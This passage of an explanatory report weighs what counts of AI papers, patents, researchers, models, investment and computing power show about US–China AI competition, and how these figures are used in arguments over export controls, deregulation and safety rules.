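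Companies have withdrawn less than the fall to six suggests. Google alone had seven papers in the 2024 list and Microsoft had five, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners.

### Where do leading researchers work?

The most striking recent evidence for China has a similar problem. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment's Carnegie China centre, studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

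NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the study covered more than 10,000 of those authors. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission platform. AI tools processed the histories, and people checked the results. The exact size of the change is uncertain because authors with complete histories may differ from the rest and the 2022 sample was much smaller. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a swing this large, from 19 points behind to seven ahead.

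Much of the change comes from researchers who stay in China. Among those who took their first degree there, the share working in China rose from 57% to 69%. The United States still has a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China has a net loss of 1,729. In a broader count that covers authors and inventors, Stanford HAI also finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country.

The Carnegie study can only count people who publish. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University is now, which could mean that Google's researchers have become less prominent or that they publish less of their work. A fairly small number of missing people could change the result. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares as 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States, a difference of 640 people in a sample of 10,000. The two countries would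 be level if American companies employed 640 more researchers of this standard who no longer publish than Chinese companies did. Nobody has counted those researchers, so the study is much better evidence about who publishes leading research than about who builds the leading models.

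## What do these figures prove in arguments about US–China competition?

People have used these counts to argue that the United States should deregulate AI, that its current policy is working, that it should sell China more chips, and that it can adopt safety rules without falling behind. Each argument also needs a premise about the policy's effects, which counts of papers, patents or models don't measure. Most of the disagreement is about those effects.

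### China is overtaking, so America must spend more and regulate less

In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (2020), Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt expected China to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. They noted that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018, and cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for AI that China would lead in the most-cited 10% of papers in 2020 and the most-cited 1% by 2025. They wanted a national effort in response, and listed further regulation and antitrust action among the "headwinds" facing American AI.

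Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress. In its 2021 report, the commission called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But TechHQ's *Which country is emerging as the global leader in AI?* quotes the commission's view that America could compete without ending joint AI research with China.

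The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, makes a newer version of the argument. In August 2026 it warned that China was gathering factory and other business data that can't be scraped from the web. Its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, asked Congress for a national data strategy. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha, reported his request and treated the warning as hype. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights".

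The order of events partly supports Allison and Schmidt. China took the lead in the most-cited 10% of AI papers, though perhaps later than they forecast, and Chinese models then moved closer to the frontier. But Allison and Schmidt assume that the country with the most papers and patents now will have the best AI later.

The argument for regulating less depends on another premise, that regulation would hold America back. China's experience casts some doubt on this. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) described Chinese rules that made companies "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and a draft that would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data. Chinese models still gained on American ones over the next three years. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, a 2025 assessment by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that China's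 rules probably slow only developers who want to release products to the public. Strict rules on products are therefore compatible with fast progress, but rules on frontier research could have a different effect.

Calls to spend more on AI leave open what the money should be spent on. Universities write most AI papers, while companies make over 90% of notable models. A government that wanted to regain the lead in papers would fund universities and make it easier for foreign students to get visas. Those policies may be worthwhile, but they are different from military contracts or lighter rules for AI companies.

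### How Chinese officials and state media use the figures

*China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that a Chinese government website reposted, opens with China's first places in papers, citations, patents and industrial robots. The US lead in top models and higher-impact patents appears in the fifth paragraph. Everything in the article is accurate, but a reader who stops before that paragraph will miss the US lead.

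WIPO's patent figures are used in a similar way. Zhang Yi's Guangming Daily article *我国生成式人工智能专利保有量全球领先* (2026) reports that Yang Fan, spokesman for China's trade promotion council, cited WIPO's report on generative AI as proof of China's "absolute lead" in patents held and added that four of the five largest owners were Chinese. The article doesn't mention that few generative AI inventions have patent filings in more than one jurisdiction. Yang also promoted the council's own patent agencies, one of which had handled more than 2,300 AI applications.

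### Do papers and patents predict frontier models?

Citation share and patent counts are poor predictors of which country will build the leading AI models. China passed the United States in citation share in the late 2010s, but every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index. OpenAI, a leading developer, files very few patents.

Comparing two countries over a few years is a weak test of whether paper counts predict notable models, but figures from other regions also suggest that they don't. The United States ranks fourth in AI papers, behind China, Europe and India, yet only about 15 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came from outside the US and China.

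The best evidence on the other side comes from *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution and HAI that traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had never held one outside China. Even if the other 85 had all worked abroad, 41% of the full group would have had entirely Chinese careers. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there.

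The universities behind China's paper count also train people who can build a model close to the frontier. Foreign experience still seems to matter at the top. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers in China, and the 80 authors with some American affiliation are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

Johnston and Zegart's study can't show that a country's output of papers predicts its success in building models, because they chose a company that had already succeeded. A proper test would also need data on the staff of Chinese companies that failed. It is plausible that a country needs a large research community to build frontier models, but that beyond a certain size other factors determine who builds the best ones.

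### Money and chips

One of those things is money. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates Chinese spending, because it leaves out state-backed "guidance funds", which invest a mixture of public and private money. Recorded Future estimated that these funds put about $16 billion a year into AI companies between 2013 and 2023. Adding that to the 2025 figure gives:

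285.9 / (12.4 + 16) ≈ 10

The correction is rough because the $16 billion covers earlier years, is based on a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and big data, and may include some private money twice. But the gap would still be large even if the true state figure were double that.

Computing power is the other big difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. If that is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2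 million.

Comparing two sites could mislead if China spread its chips over many smaller ones, but the national figures also show a large gap. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%.

Electricity explains little of this. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. These totals include ordinary data centres, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Still, China seems much shorter of advanced chips than of buildings and power.

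The record since 2020 counts against Allison and Schmidt's claim from that year that "brain power matters more than computing power", though the claim was reasonable at the time.

### America leads where it matters, so its policy works

ITIF argued in 2024 that the United States was better at turning research into products, citing its lead in notable models. It credited private companies and what had been "until now, a supportive regulatory environment". Supporters of export controls can cite the same lead in defense of their policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, which could erode the American advantage. ITIF thought the controls had achieved little and had pushed China to develop its own technology.

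Both arguments assume that the policy caused the lead, but the timing weakens that assumption for export controls. Washington introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022. The United States already led by 16 notable models to 3 in the 14 November 2022 snapshot, and those models were in development well before October.

The United States has kept its lead in notable AI models through several changes in American policy, so the lead is weak evidence for any one of those policies. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary.

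The evidence that export controls are having an effect is better for chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and argue that export controls restrict its most important ways of catching up. This is evidence of an effect on chips, but how much further Chinese models would have advanced without the controls is unknown.

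### China has the researchers, so chip controls can't hold it back

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the best-known version of this argument in December 2025. According to the CSIS transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that China published 70% of the previous year's AI patents. He thought American models were about six months ahead. He also said that Nvidia's absence from China had "absolutely" not set back the country's AI industry.

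Huang, who sells the chips in question, argues that China has talented people. He also expects Chinese engineers who can't buy from Nvidia to build a complete alternative, from chips to applications, and then export it. Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that it was a mistake not to have Chinese researchers build on American technology.

Huang's patent figure is, if anything, slightly low. His figure for researchers is more ambiguous, because he said "Chinese" in December and "in China" in the earlier remarks. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that nearly half of the authors sampled from the 2022 NeurIPS conference were originally from China, while Chinese institutions employed only 28%. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers they tracked who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Many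 of the Chinese researchers in Huang's figure therefore work for American institutions. The "in China" version has since become more accurate, as the share working there was 41% in 2025, according to the Carnegie China study.

The premise is that good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese models would be strong evidence for it if their developers had used only the chips available to them under the controls, but many had others. The Fortune commentary cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power and eight times the capacity of Horinger. It also cites research by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which found that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power. The two estimates come from different groups, so adding them may not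 give a reliable total. But they suggest that China's recent models were developed under leaky controls and aren't a good guide to what it could do under tight ones.

Copying is another possible explanation for China's progress. House committees concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). If so, the small gap between the countries' models is weaker evidence of China's research strength than it appears.

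Huang's forecast about chips is easier to check with arithmetic. He said China's semiconductor industry doubles every year while the rest of the world's grows by 20–30%. If Huawei starts with 1/25 of Nvidia's output and doubles its own every year while Nvidia's grows by 25%, the ratio of its output to Nvidia's grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Huawei would then catch up in about seven years, which is soon for a country planning its industry but a long time in AI. It would take longer if Nvidia grew faster than the rest of the industry.

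The talent figures support the narrower claim that export controls won't stop China from training excellent researchers. The DeepSeek study suggests that China no longer needs American universities to train them. But the controls can limit how many experiments those researchers run and how large a model they train.

### Does the American lead leave room for safety rules?

Toner and colleagues argued in 2023 that Congress could regulate AI from "a position of strength". Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind those of the US. Chinese developers also faced censorship, a shortage of chips and heavier regulation.

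Industry leaders disagreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that year that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry so much that China or someone else would make faster progress. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, made the same argument. Transformer reports that a warning on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

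The lead is now much smaller than it was in 2023, with most estimates between four and eight months. Whether that leaves enough room depends on how much a rule slows companies down. Suppose a rule slows American progress by 10% and leaves China's pace unchanged. America then loses 1.2 months of its lead each year:

- A two-year lead lasts 20 years.
- A six-month lead lasts five years.

A complete halt would use up a six-month lead in six months. The claim that "any slowdown hands China the lead" is therefore true only for long delays. None of the four counts measures how much a particular safety rule would delay anyone, which both sides would need to establish.

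The calculation also assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. Toner and colleagues compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. The House committees' finding about extracted capabilities supports this comparison, although people usually cite it in favour of a tougher policy. But a follower can keep copying until it catches up, so dependence on American models is much less of an obstacle to China drawing level during an American pause than to its pulling ahead.

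An agreement by both countries to slow down equally would avoid this problem, because the lead would stay the same. The agreement would need a way to check compliance, and China would have to accept staying slightly behind. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for cooperation in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against letting any other country set the global standard. Around the same time, according to Transformer, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

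China may have a different goal in AI from the one American opponents of regulation describe. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Congress in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI, so they might try even if the government isn't interested.

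### Adoption or invention?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, one of Toner's co-authors, questions the importance of both papers and frontier models. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy. He argues that the ability to spread them matters especially for technologies with many uses, such as AI. He found China weak in this respect, citing regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and the country's limited adoption of earlier information technology.

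Others accept his reasoning but reach the opposite conclusion about China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open Chinese models make AI cheap to use in factories, where its use generates data from the physical world, and that this advantage could persist even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks. The available numbers don't settle the matter. China installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to Stanford HAI, and the US ranked only 24th for AI adoption. But many industrial robots use little AI. Recorded Future couldn't say which country was ahead in adoption, and the one measure it cited in China's favour was patents, which show intended rather than actual use.

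Ding's argument is strongest if the frontier moves slowly enough for adoption to matter. Some American policymakers expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves very rapidly and the first country to achieve this gains a lasting advantage. This could happen, for example, if AI sped up AI research. If AI doubled the pace of progress in both countries and the follower stayed six months behind, the gap in ability between their AI systems would double.

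People disagree about whether that gap would give the leader lasting power, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the race narrative, calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". But if AI does take over much of the research, progress will depend less on the number of human researchers and more on the number of chips available to run AI researchers. That would make America's lead in computing power more important than it is today, and China's lead in papers less important.
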